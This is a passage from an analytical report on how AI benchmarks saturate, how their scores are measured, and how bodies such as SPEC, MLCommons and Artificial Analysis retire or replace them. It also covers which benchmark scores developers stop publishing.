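| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted harness | 8 |

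The November 2026 HLE score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model could use tools, while o1 scored 8% without them, so the rise reflects both better models and access to tools.

Most of the latest scores date from the same month, so newer benchmarks tend to have shorter histories in the last column, however slowly models improve on them. A benchmark from March 2026, for example, can't have a history longer than eight months in November. The column's fall from 61 months to 8 therefore doesn't confirm that each new test wears out faster than the one before.

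The speed at which scores rose is a better measure. Scores went up by about 1.7 points a month on GPQA, 3 on HLE, 5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 9 on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. These rates point to acceleration, but the squared scoring of ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates its rise. HLE and ARC-AGI-2 also appeared within months of each other, so the difference between their rates must come from the kind of task rather than the date.

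Nearly all of the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores, from below 20% to 87.5%, took place within about a year, which is at least as fast as the rise on ARC-AGI-2. The main difference is that ARC-AGI-1 had a long wait before any method worked. ARC-AGI-2 did not, because models that reason step by step already existed when it came out.

Saturation didn't steadily speed up among older language benchmarks either. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE (2018) in 14 months and on SuperGLUE (2019) in about 20, but took 30 months to reach 86.4% on MMLU (2020). HLE has already lasted longer than GLUE did.

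All of these benchmarks are also famous, partly because their scores rose quickly. Tests whose scores barely move attract less attention. The top score on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, was 33.2% when it entered the Artificial Analysis Index in September 2026 and 33% in late October. Two months is too short to call that stagnation, but such a test would not appear on a list of well-known successors until its scores jumped.

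Scores on HLE at first rose more slowly than its makers had thought they might. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues considered it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of the year. The top score on the public leaderboard in early 2026 was about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on a detective-style reasoning test.

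## How fast benchmarks saturate, and what predicts it: studies of 2022 to 2026

Two research groups have looked beyond the famous benchmarks to larger collections. Ott and colleagues tracked record scores on thousands of language and vision benchmarks up to the early 2020s. Akhtar and colleagues measured how close the best models' scores were to each other on 60 language benchmarks, and found them tightly bunched on about half.

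### Record scores on thousands of benchmarks

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that collected benchmark results from published papers. They looked at record scores, which beat every earlier result on the same benchmark. They studied the shape of a score history only if the benchmark had at least five records over at least a year, and 654 of the 3,765 benchmarks qualified. Some of these had several metrics, so there were 1,079 histories in total, and the 460 steady rises, 378 early plateaus and 241 late jumps are counts of metrics rather than benchmarks.

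A program sorted the histories by shape after rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1. The researchers also expressed every new record as a share of the benchmark's total gain:

r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} the one before it, A the first result and M the last record. Suppose the records on one benchmark are 50%, 70%, 75% and 78%. The total gain is 28 points, and the three steps make up 71%, 18% and 11% of it, which looks like a plateau. Records of 70%, 90%, 95% and 98% give the same curve, although the second benchmark has at most 2 points left and the first may have 22. The 378 plateaus therefore include both saturation and stagnation. They also include benchmarks researchers had lost interest in. Ott and colleagues name this loss of interest as a third cause but can't separate it from the others.

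The study also put each benchmark into one of four classes for every year:

| Class | Results in that year |
|---|---|
| New | The benchmark's first result |
| Reporting records | At least one new record on an established benchmark |
| No record | No results, or none that beat the record |
| Disbanded | No results in that year or any later one |

A benchmark counts as "disbanded" here if researchers abandoned it, even without an announcement. Researchers created language benchmarks at a growing rate from 2015 to 2018 and more slowly in 2020. From 2019, many existing ones had no new records. Few benchmarks were disbanded before 2020, and the number peaked in 2021. That peak is partly due to the cutoff in the data, which were exported in July 2022. A benchmark with its last result in 2020 counts as disbanded in 2021, even if somebody used it again in 2023.

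Papers with Code was also incomplete. To estimate the gap, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers, and 14 reported a record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 would contain one, but Papers with Code had records from only 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on just 14 papers, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing results make a benchmark look flat or abandoned when it isn't, and they lower the share of benchmarks with results from three or more dates, which was 51%. The study is therefore better evidence that benchmarks follow different paths than of how fast they progress.

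Ott and colleagues also compared 20 heavily used datasets from 2018 with 20 that few papers had used. The makers of 35% of the popular datasets had advertised a leaderboard, while none of the others had one. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the rest. Being part of a competition made no clear difference. Popular datasets also tended to contain more separate tests. Ott and colleagues recommend this design partly because it should delay saturation, but they did not test whether it is linked to lifespan. GLUE had nine tasks, yet models passed its human baseline in 14 months.

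### An index based on the top five models

Akhtar and colleagues started from 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly kept text benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard. For each one, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is a standard error for the gap. For accuracy scores on a test of n questions, it is

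SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5)

The index S is close to 1 when the five models have similar scores and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The ordinary standard error divides by n, while this one divides by the square root of n. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues chose the power of 0.5 as a compromise, because the full n makes the index depend heavily on test size and leaving n out ignores it. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on 10,000 questions:

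| Power of n | Questions counted | Standard error of the gap | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.46 points | Almost 0 | Very low |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4.6 points | 0.47 | Moderate |
| 0 | 1 | 46 points | 0.99 | Very high |

The same two scores can indicate almost no saturation or almost complete saturation. When the researchers changed the power from 0.5 to 1 for the 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% kept their label, and when they changed it to 0, 23.3% did. Most benchmarks moved to a neighbouring label, and their ranking changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The index is therefore reasonably good at showing which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the count of 29 out of 60 depends on a choice of power that could easily have been different.

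The ordinary standard error gives another way to read the results. The fourth column of this table converts five published examples to that scale:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2.9 | 0.77 |
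| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 4.2 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 8.7 | 0.22 |

The overall scores on LiveBench and on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, can't separate the first model from the fifth. LiveCodeBench also counts as highly saturated, but the gap between its first and fifth models is well above the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Some of the 29 benchmarks could probably still rank their top models. A margin wider than 1.96 standard errors may be justified, because differences between harnesses can move scores by several points. But this error doesn't shrink as a test gets longer, so adjusting by the square root of the number of questions is only a rough way to allow for it.

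LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best score was only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but the index alone isn't enough to distinguish stagnation from saturation.

A simpler rule is to call a benchmark saturated once any model reaches a fixed score. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) uses 80% and counts 27 saturated benchmarks among 52 that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used. That 52% share is close to the 48% from the index, but the two rules can classify the same benchmark differently. LiveBench, at 79%, is just below the fixed score, while the invented test, with scores of 90% and 86%, is above it. A benchmark with a ceiling below 80%, such as the first version of FrontierMath, could never count as saturated under the fixed-score rule.

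### Age, test size and private questions

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant. If each group had about 20 benchmarks, the 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

The figure for the young benchmarks is more informative than the trend. The best models already scored close together on more than four in ten of them within two years of the benchmarks' release. However, the study doesn't follow any benchmark over time. Older benchmarks have had longer to saturate, but newer ones faced stronger models from the start. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that developers dropped quickly, because most benchmarks had to appear in five reports to be included.

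Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with age, test size and other properties together. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the model accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sixty benchmarks are few for a model with so many properties, and test size is already part of the index. Scores of 90% and 86% give an index of 0.84 on 500 questions and 0.47 on 10,000, so a larger test gets a lower index for the same scores. The result therefore doesn't show that AI models take longer to master a large test. The advice to write more questions is still sound, because a larger test can separate closer models.

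Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample included only eight private benchmarks. The share of them that is saturated therefore has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points either way, so a substantial benefit from keeping benchmarks private could have gone unnoticed. Privacy can still help prevent inflated scores, even if it doesn't stop models' scores from bunching together.

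Differences in age make two other comparisons hard to interpret. The 16 multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than the 44 in English only, but they were also newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the rest, but they were also 21 months older. Faults may make a benchmark easier to exploit, or people may have had more time to find faults in the older benchmarks. Multiple-choice benchmarks and those that require a written answer were similar in age, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between them.

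Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because benchmarks often become outdated faster than officials can update the lists. They consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, since it can make a question about what models can do seem settled when it isn't.

### Benchmarks that seemed to resist saturation

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult language tasks, as examples that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. Later results suggest that saturation was only delayed. In slides prepared in June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation ended after a technical breakthrough. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 95.8% in November 2026.

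Humanity's Last Exam had a low index of 0.22. Its best score has since risen to 74.2%, with tools. A model marked wrong on every disputed question could score at most 11 points higher than that.

*Finding Unsaturated Evals* (Gao, 2026) listed benchmarks on which models still had room to improve in February. One was SWE-bench Pro, where the top score was 58%. By June it had risen to 80.3%, above most estimates of the benchmark's ceiling. The list also included FrontierMath, with a top score of 50%. If that score comes from the first three tiers of the original version, it would be only seven points below the ceiling.

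A participant in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed* is less alarmed. The participant said that tests on which models score near zero used to be very easy to make and now take more ingenuity, but that coding agents had just caused a sudden jump in ability. Benchmark makers had already been through similar jumps, including one around the time of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Benchmarks* suggests that visual puzzles still leave room for tests that are easy to grade, and that one person can make an interesting one in a week. Another option is to keep the format and make the tasks longer. The new tests could still saturate just as quickly as the old ones.

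### Saturation caused by pass-or-fail scoring

Models can also look equal because the scoring rule discards the differences between them. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents. Many of the tasks produce a quantity, such as a contest score or a program's speedup, but most agent benchmarks reduce each run to a pass or a fail.

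On ALE-Bench, the contest scores separate the top ten agents. The same ten agents tie when runs are graded only on whether they at least match the median human's score, although nearly half of their runs beat it. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests don't measure.

The usual response to such a tie is a harder version of the benchmark. Hu argues that raising the pass mark on the same tasks only recreates the problem at the higher mark, and proposes partial credit on a logarithmic scale instead. Suppose a task is to make a program at least twice as fast. An agent that makes it 2.1 times as fast and one that makes it 20 times as fast both pass. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling earns the same credit, the second agent earns about four times as much as the first.

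Hu's scale has an upper and a lower limit, so agents could eventually bunch together near the top. The method also can't help with questions that have only right and wrong answers, such as MMLU's. It might not have kept SWE-bench Verified useful either, where the differences between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the tests. Correcting those errors changed the order of neighbouring agents no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's successes did.

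### Hardt's case for rankings over scores

Bunching at the top matters especially if the main purpose of a benchmark is to rank models. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the study of training on the test task, argues that ranking is the main purpose. Hardt (2025) opens a book on benchmarks with common objections, including that researchers exploit quirks in the data and that results may not carry over to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts these objections but asks why benchmarks have worked anyway. Hardt uses the phrase "the mistake that made machine learning" for researchers' practice of putting test sets online and testing against them for years, although under statistical theory test sets should be locked away.

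He answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracy changes even between similar datasets. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, as they do on ImageNet. The ImageNet order also holds on many other datasets, as it did on the new test images of 2019. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy pictures from the web that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

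This makes sense if most differences between datasets affect every model in much the same way. Harder photographs or more wrong labels lower all the scores without necessarily changing which model is best.

Hardt's evidence is strongest for models that are far apart. Winning error rates in the ImageNet challenge fell more than tenfold, so designs from different years differed enough to keep their order. Two models a tenth of a point apart could swap places on a new dataset by chance. The evidence is therefore weaker for the top five models on a crowded leaderboard, where developers most want a ranking. If rankings are the main product of a benchmark, it stops being useful when the best models can't be separated, whatever their scores. That is a reason to prefer an index like the one Akhtar and colleagues use to a fixed threshold of 80%. But a ranking of this year's models doesn't show how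 much they have improved since last year.

### Why rankings are less stable for language models

Hardt doesn't expect the stability of the ImageNet era to continue by itself. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. One reason they are broken is unequal preparation, which can put a weaker model ahead of a better one. His remedy, as in the study of MMLU and GSM8K, is to give every model the same practice before the test.

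Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt compares it to an election, where no method of combining the voters' preferences is perfect. The more varied the tasks, the more the result depends on things that should be irrelevant, such as which weak models are on the list. An invented example with four models shows how this can happen:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
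| A | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| B | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| D | 65% | 65% | 63% |

Suppose the leaderboard orders models by their average rank across the tasks. With only A and B on it, A ranks first, first and second, so it leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. When C and D join, A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2. B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. Averaging the scores themselves would keep A ahead, 80% to 78%, but then one task with unusually large differences can decide the result, as the pronoun puzzles did when MT-DNN passed the human baseline on GLUE.

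Hardt considers the last problem the most serious. As models become better than the people who assess them, researchers are running out of ways to check their answers. Researchers can use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of human-labelled answers. However, when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. A researcher with 1,000 human labels and unlimited model judgements would then get, at most, the precision of 2,000 human labels, which narrows the margin of error by about 30%.

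## Who decides that a benchmark is finished

A saturation index can show that a benchmark is saturated, but nobody has to act on it. ImageNet's organisers could end their challenge in 2017 by not holding another round. The makers of a downloadable benchmark cannot do this, because anyone with a copy can keep running it and publishing scores. Such a benchmark ends when the people who collect results, compile rankings or announce new models stop using it, and they decide to stop in very different ways.

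### SPEC and MLPerf: retirement by committee

The most formal procedure comes from outside AI. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is an industry body whose tests measure the speed of computers. Its SPEC CPU 2017 suite times processors on 43 demanding programs. By April 2026, SPEC had published more than 51,000 results for it. The successor, SPEC CPU 2026, came out in May 2026, and SPEC announced a timetable for closing the old suite:

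| Date in 2026 | What happens to new SPEC CPU 2017 results |
|---|---|
| Until 10 August | SPEC accepts them on their own |
| 10 August to 2 November | SPEC accepts them only with a SPEC CPU 2026 result for the same machine |
| After 2 November | SPEC accepts no more |
| 17 November | The suite is retired and technical support ends |

SPEC said the middle stage was meant to fill its website with results for the new suite. The rule also produced machines with scores on both suites. These are useful because SPEC's fair use rules forbid direct comparisons between major versions but allow approximate historical comparisons based on machines tested on both. If one machine scores 200 on an old suite and 50 on a new one, an analyst can divide other old scores by four to estimate their equivalents on the new suite. Another machine might give a ratio of five, so the analyst has to make clear that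 the result is approximate.

SPEC usually retires a suite because a newer one exists or because the old one is too outdated to support. Old results stay on SPEC's website, because its policy is to preserve the history. Licence holders can still run a retired suite privately, and they can publish new SPEC CPU 2017 results elsewhere if they disclose that the suite is retired. SPEC can impose such conditions because it owns the trademarks and sells the licences, at $1,000 for a new commercial customer. People who release free AI benchmarks rarely have comparable control over how others use them.

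MLPerf Training is a set of tests, run by MLCommons, that measures how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a target accuracy. Between rounds, a panel of experts decides which tests to add, update or remove, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). In the November 2025 round, the panel replaced BERT with Llama 3.1 8B, and Stable Diffusion v2 with the image generator Flux.1.

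BERT had been in the suite since 2020. MLCommons considered it badly out of date as a stand-in for modern language models, and its working group set up a task force to find a replacement. The suite already included a test based on the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, but that test needs at least 256 graphics processors, which excludes many organisations. The task force therefore looked for a modern model that could run on a single server. Llama 3.1 8B met that condition, and teams could reuse much of their software from the larger test.

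Stable Diffusion v2 lasted only two years. MLCommons (2025) explains that the leading image generators had since become larger and used a different internal design, so the time needed to train the old model had become a poor guide to current work.

Saturation played no part in these decisions, because a speed test has no maximum score and a faster machine can always get a better result. SPEC and MLCommons have to judge whether a test still resembles the work people do with computers, and they can't determine that from the scores.

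The companies whose products are tested help decide when a benchmark is finished. MLCommons invites companies that submit results to join its working group. NVIDIA reports that its chips were the fastest on all seven tests in the November 2025 round. The sample code for the new Llama test uses NVIDIA's software, although MLCommons also checked it on chips from AMD, an NVIDIA competitor. At SPEC, members have four weeks to comment on a suite before the committee that develops it votes on whether to recommend its release. Having competitors on the same committees probably makes it harder for one company to get a test removed just because its products do badly.

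### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis decides alone which tests belong in its Intelligence Index. It changed the index nine times in 2026, counting minor revisions. The largest change was version 5, on 27 October:

| Test | Subject | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | Added | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on the command line | Added | 15% |
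| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and invented answers | Revised | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | Replaced Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | Revised and shortened | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Kept | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | Kept | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business software | Kept | 5% |
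| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | Kept at half its weight | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | Removed | None |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Removed | None |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | Removed | None |

Artificial Analysis says its index measures tasks that reflect how people use models today. When it announced version 5, it gave no specific reason for removing GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. In June, it had said it was removing IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

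The turnover has been fast. By the end of October, six of the ten tests in version 4.0, from January 2026, had been dropped from the index, and the other four had been replaced by revised or later versions. Version 4.0 had removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME problems, which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. The AIME problems had been in the index for only five months.

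Artificial Analysis has retired part of the CritPt benchmark. The revised version has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis left 30 of them out of the index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the 30 easier questions every time, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. In that case, leaving those questions out widens GPT-6 Astra's lead from about 6 points to 11.

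More than half of the index now depends on private questions or answers. One of the private tests, FrontierCode 2.0, came out on the same day as version 5 and immediately received 15% of the weight. Its maker, the coding company Cognition, grades models on whether a project's maintainers would merge their code, which is a stricter standard than the automated tests of SWE-bench. But outsiders had no time to look for faults before the scores counted, and they still can't inspect the tasks. Even though SWE-bench Verified was public, its serious faults came to light a year and a half after its release.

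Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5 in first place with 63. In October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The top score fell because the tests changed, so the drop isn't evidence that models got worse. Even the August release, a minor one that mainly changed the models used for grading, raised scores slightly. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time.

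The choice of tests also affects how far apart groups of models seem to be. In version 4.3, from September, the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the gap was 12 points, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weights model although its developer had not yet released the weights. Such a large change within weeks probably has more to do with the tests than with the models.

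The wider gap may mean that the new tests are harder and cover different skills. Another possible explanation is that developers of open models had prepared for the old public tests and lost that advantage on private ones, but the results don't fit this well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was furthest behind on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (by 31 points) and Terminal-Bench-Science (by 29). It led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

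### Removed from a ranking but still in use

Some tests stay in use after they leave the index. The Artificial Analysis methodology page lists IFBench and GDPval-AA among the tests that the company still runs and reports separately. The company has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME problems altogether. This distinction matters more to readers than whether a test is in the index, because a test that is still run on new models can be used to compare them with old ones.

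A label such as Epoch AI's "Flawed" on SWE-bench Verified warns readers without deleting results for several years of models. It works only for people who visit Epoch AI's page, since news stories and product announcements usually repeat the score without the label.

Trackers have a practical reason to keep old results. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Many early models have scores only on early benchmarks, so deleting those benchmarks would leave little data for placing these models on the scale.

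### What each side has to gain

Model developers judge the benchmarks on which their own models are tested. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little reason to drop benchmarks that make their models look best. Changing benchmarks also breaks the continuity of a leaderboard, undermines earlier claims and complicates public messaging. By the same reasoning, a company would be quicker to find fault with a benchmark on which its models trail.

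The decisions about SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 fit this prediction. OpenAI trailed on the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation, while Anthropic led and kept reporting its score. Both companies could defend their choices on technical grounds, so these choices are weak evidence of their motives. Technical reasons would be more convincing from a developer that withdrew from a benchmark it was leading.

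OpenAI published its evidence in both audits, with counts and examples that others could examine. But it gave no advance notice and had no procedure for the benchmark's makers to contest the finding before it took effect. Developers often leave the score out without announcing a decision.

Continued use of a benchmark brings its makers citations and influence. San Joaquin and colleagues add that makers may want to protect earlier work, software built around the benchmark, and their reputation. GLUE is a partial counterexample, because its makers declared it unsuitable while the best model still scored below the human baseline. But they had a successor ready and so stood to gain from the change.

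Artificial Analysis has a different interest, because an index on which the leading models tie is of little use to anyone choosing between them. This gives it reason to replace tests often. Two of the tests in version 5, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, are its own and together make up 30% of the weight. It also has reason to wait, since changing the tests in the week of a launch could easily look like favouring or punishing the new model. In September, Artificial Analysis said that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches.

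People who use scores to follow progress want continuity above all. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows why. It estimates how quickly the price of using AI models has fallen after adjusting for quality, as measured by benchmark scores. On the full set of benchmarks, the adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half.

Zhu then left out the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. But the estimated yearly price change shifted by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. Leaving out those benchmarks therefore matters little to someone who only wants to know which model is better, but a lot to an economist measuring how much models have improved.

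Anyone who wants to drop a benchmark also needs a replacement. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models. OpenAI's short-lived recommendation of SWE-bench Pro supports this.

### A proposal for formal retirement

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a common procedure that doesn't depend on any of these parties acting against their own interests. They build on Luccioni and colleagues' 2022 framework for retiring datasets, which included written reports and a central repository of retired datasets. They argue that benchmarks should be easier to retire than training datasets because developers can run a replacement on existing models without retraining them. This holds only while the older models remain available.

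They list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark:

| Reason | Example or explanation | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval | None specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions | Often partial: remove the leaked data |
| Statistical bias | A model scores well by calling every case normal | Often partial: rebalance the cases |
| Many wrong labels | The virology questions in MMLU | Partial or full, depending on how many |
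| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words, as a test of reasoning | Usually full |
| Outdated assumptions | Finding one fact in a long text, when real uses need several | Usually full |
| Changed meanings | Words or labels no longer mean what they did | None specified |

Partial retirement means correcting a benchmark or dropping some of its tasks, while full retirement means nobody should use it to evaluate current or future models. San Joaquin and colleagues intend the list as flexible guidance, comparable to case law, and set no thresholds. Two reviewers could therefore agree that MMLU is saturated but disagree about whether to retire it.

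The procedure has three steps. Reviewers first assess the benchmark by tracking its scores, reading published criticism and asking users for their views. They then write a report that gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. The report should also leave a way for researchers to keep using the benchmark for study. The last step is to notify users with a visible mark wherever the benchmark is listed, much like the retraction notice on a scientific paper. Users who rely on the benchmark for critical systems also receive direct messages.

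A benchmark's makers would normally start the retirement process, but a government agency or industry group could start it if the makers were unwilling or had disappeared. Anyone who disagreed could appeal. The appeals process would need a named contact and a deadline, and the makers could propose a partial retirement instead.

In one invented case, a safety institute urgently retires a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and tells the university group that created it only afterwards. The group appeals and offers to fix the faults. The institute asks the group to add more data sources and new compounds, then directs users to the improved version.

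San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the European Commission's AI Office should keep lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those related to biological weapons. The Office would examine developers' published scores and research on contamination, consult experts or test models itself, and then notify national authorities. Companies with models on the EU market would have to update their documentation by a set date. This would give retirement more force than it has when one developer advises others to stop using a benchmark.

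SPEC already keeps a list of this kind for its own processor suites. The list goes back to 1989 and gives retirement dates for several of them. But SPEC controls those suites, whereas a public authority would be ruling on other people's benchmarks.

A weakness of the proposal is that it is slow. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a partly fictional sample report that retires much of the original SWE-bench. It announces the decision in May 2025, effective that November, and recommends SWE-bench Verified as the alternative. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that effective date. Terminal-Bench 2.1 spent about three months in the Intelligence Index, half the sample report's notice period. A list that takes six months to take effect could direct users to a replacement that is about to fail.

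### Finished for some models and not for others

The main objection to a central list is that a benchmark can be too easy for the leading models and still useful for weaker ones. A harder successor doesn't necessarily measure the weaker models well. The best model scored 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored below 10%. With 70 tasks, a score of 8% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the test can barely rank those models.

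The shortened CritPt has the same limitation. Suppose one small model solves 15 of the 30 easier questions, another solves 5, and neither solves any of the 40 hard ones. They score 21% and 7% on the full set, but both score zero on the hard subset.

San Joaquin and colleagues anticipate this objection and recommend separate lists for different contexts, depending on what the model is for and who is evaluating it. Artificial Analysis already works roughly this way. It reports scores on all 70 CritPt questions outside the index. It has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro but still uses a short version of the translated MMLU questions to compare how well models work in 16 languages.

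This reply answers the objection well for saturation, which depends on the models being compared, and for contamination, which depends on what each model was trained on. It is less convincing for faulty tasks, because a wrong answer key is wrong for small models too. It would be better to correct or remove those questions for everyone.

Separate lists would also need regular revision, because smaller developers catch up, as Sarvam AI has on MMLU.

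## Scores that stop being published and leaderboards that close

Few benchmarks are formally retired. More often, a developer leaves a score out of its next announcement, or the website that collected the scores shuts down. Researchers may still be able to run the benchmark, but the published series of scores ends.

### What 11 developers highlighted in 2025

The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues studied mostly highlighted different benchmarks in their 2025 announcements, so companies can be compared on only a few tests. The most common test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers had chosen their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the fifteenth test less than 3% of the time.

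Developers also categorize the same test differently, which makes its scores harder to follow. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

One year of data can't show whether developers dropped benchmarks over time, and Baack and colleagues say they can't use it to study broader trends. A test that appeared in only one release may have been new, since 28.1% of the benchmarks dated from 2025 itself. The study also left out model cards, the longer documents that often accompany a release, so a score missing from an announcement may have appeared in a model card.

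Criticism doesn't necessarily end a benchmark's use. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its audit in July 2025. The exam was only six months old then and still spreading, so its use might have grown even faster without the audit.

### Two OpenAI release pages, 13 months apart

Comparing one developer's announcements over time shows more clearly which scores stop being published. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) has 29 rows of scores, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has 40. Only GPQA Diamond appears on both pages under the same name and version.

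The table lists some of the tests that disappeared or changed. The two July 2026 scores come from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gmagazine reposted.

| Benchmark | Subject | Earlier score | September 2026 | Reason OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | Writing under set constraints | 99.0% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| Tau2-bench telecom | Customer service with tools | 96.7% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
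| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94.6% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.3% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| Aider polyglot | Editing code | 88.0% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 84.2% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74.9% (August 2025) | No score | Contamination and faulty tests |
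| MultiChallenge | Long conversations | 69.6% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| Tau2-bench airline | Customer service with tools | 62.6% (August 2025) | No score | None found |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software | 64.6% (July 2026) | No score | Faulty tests |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work | 1,747.8 Elo (July 2026) | No score | None found |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 24.8% without tools (August 2025) | 57.2% with tools | None found |
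| GPQA Diamond | Science | 85.7% (August 2025) | 96.0% | Still reported |

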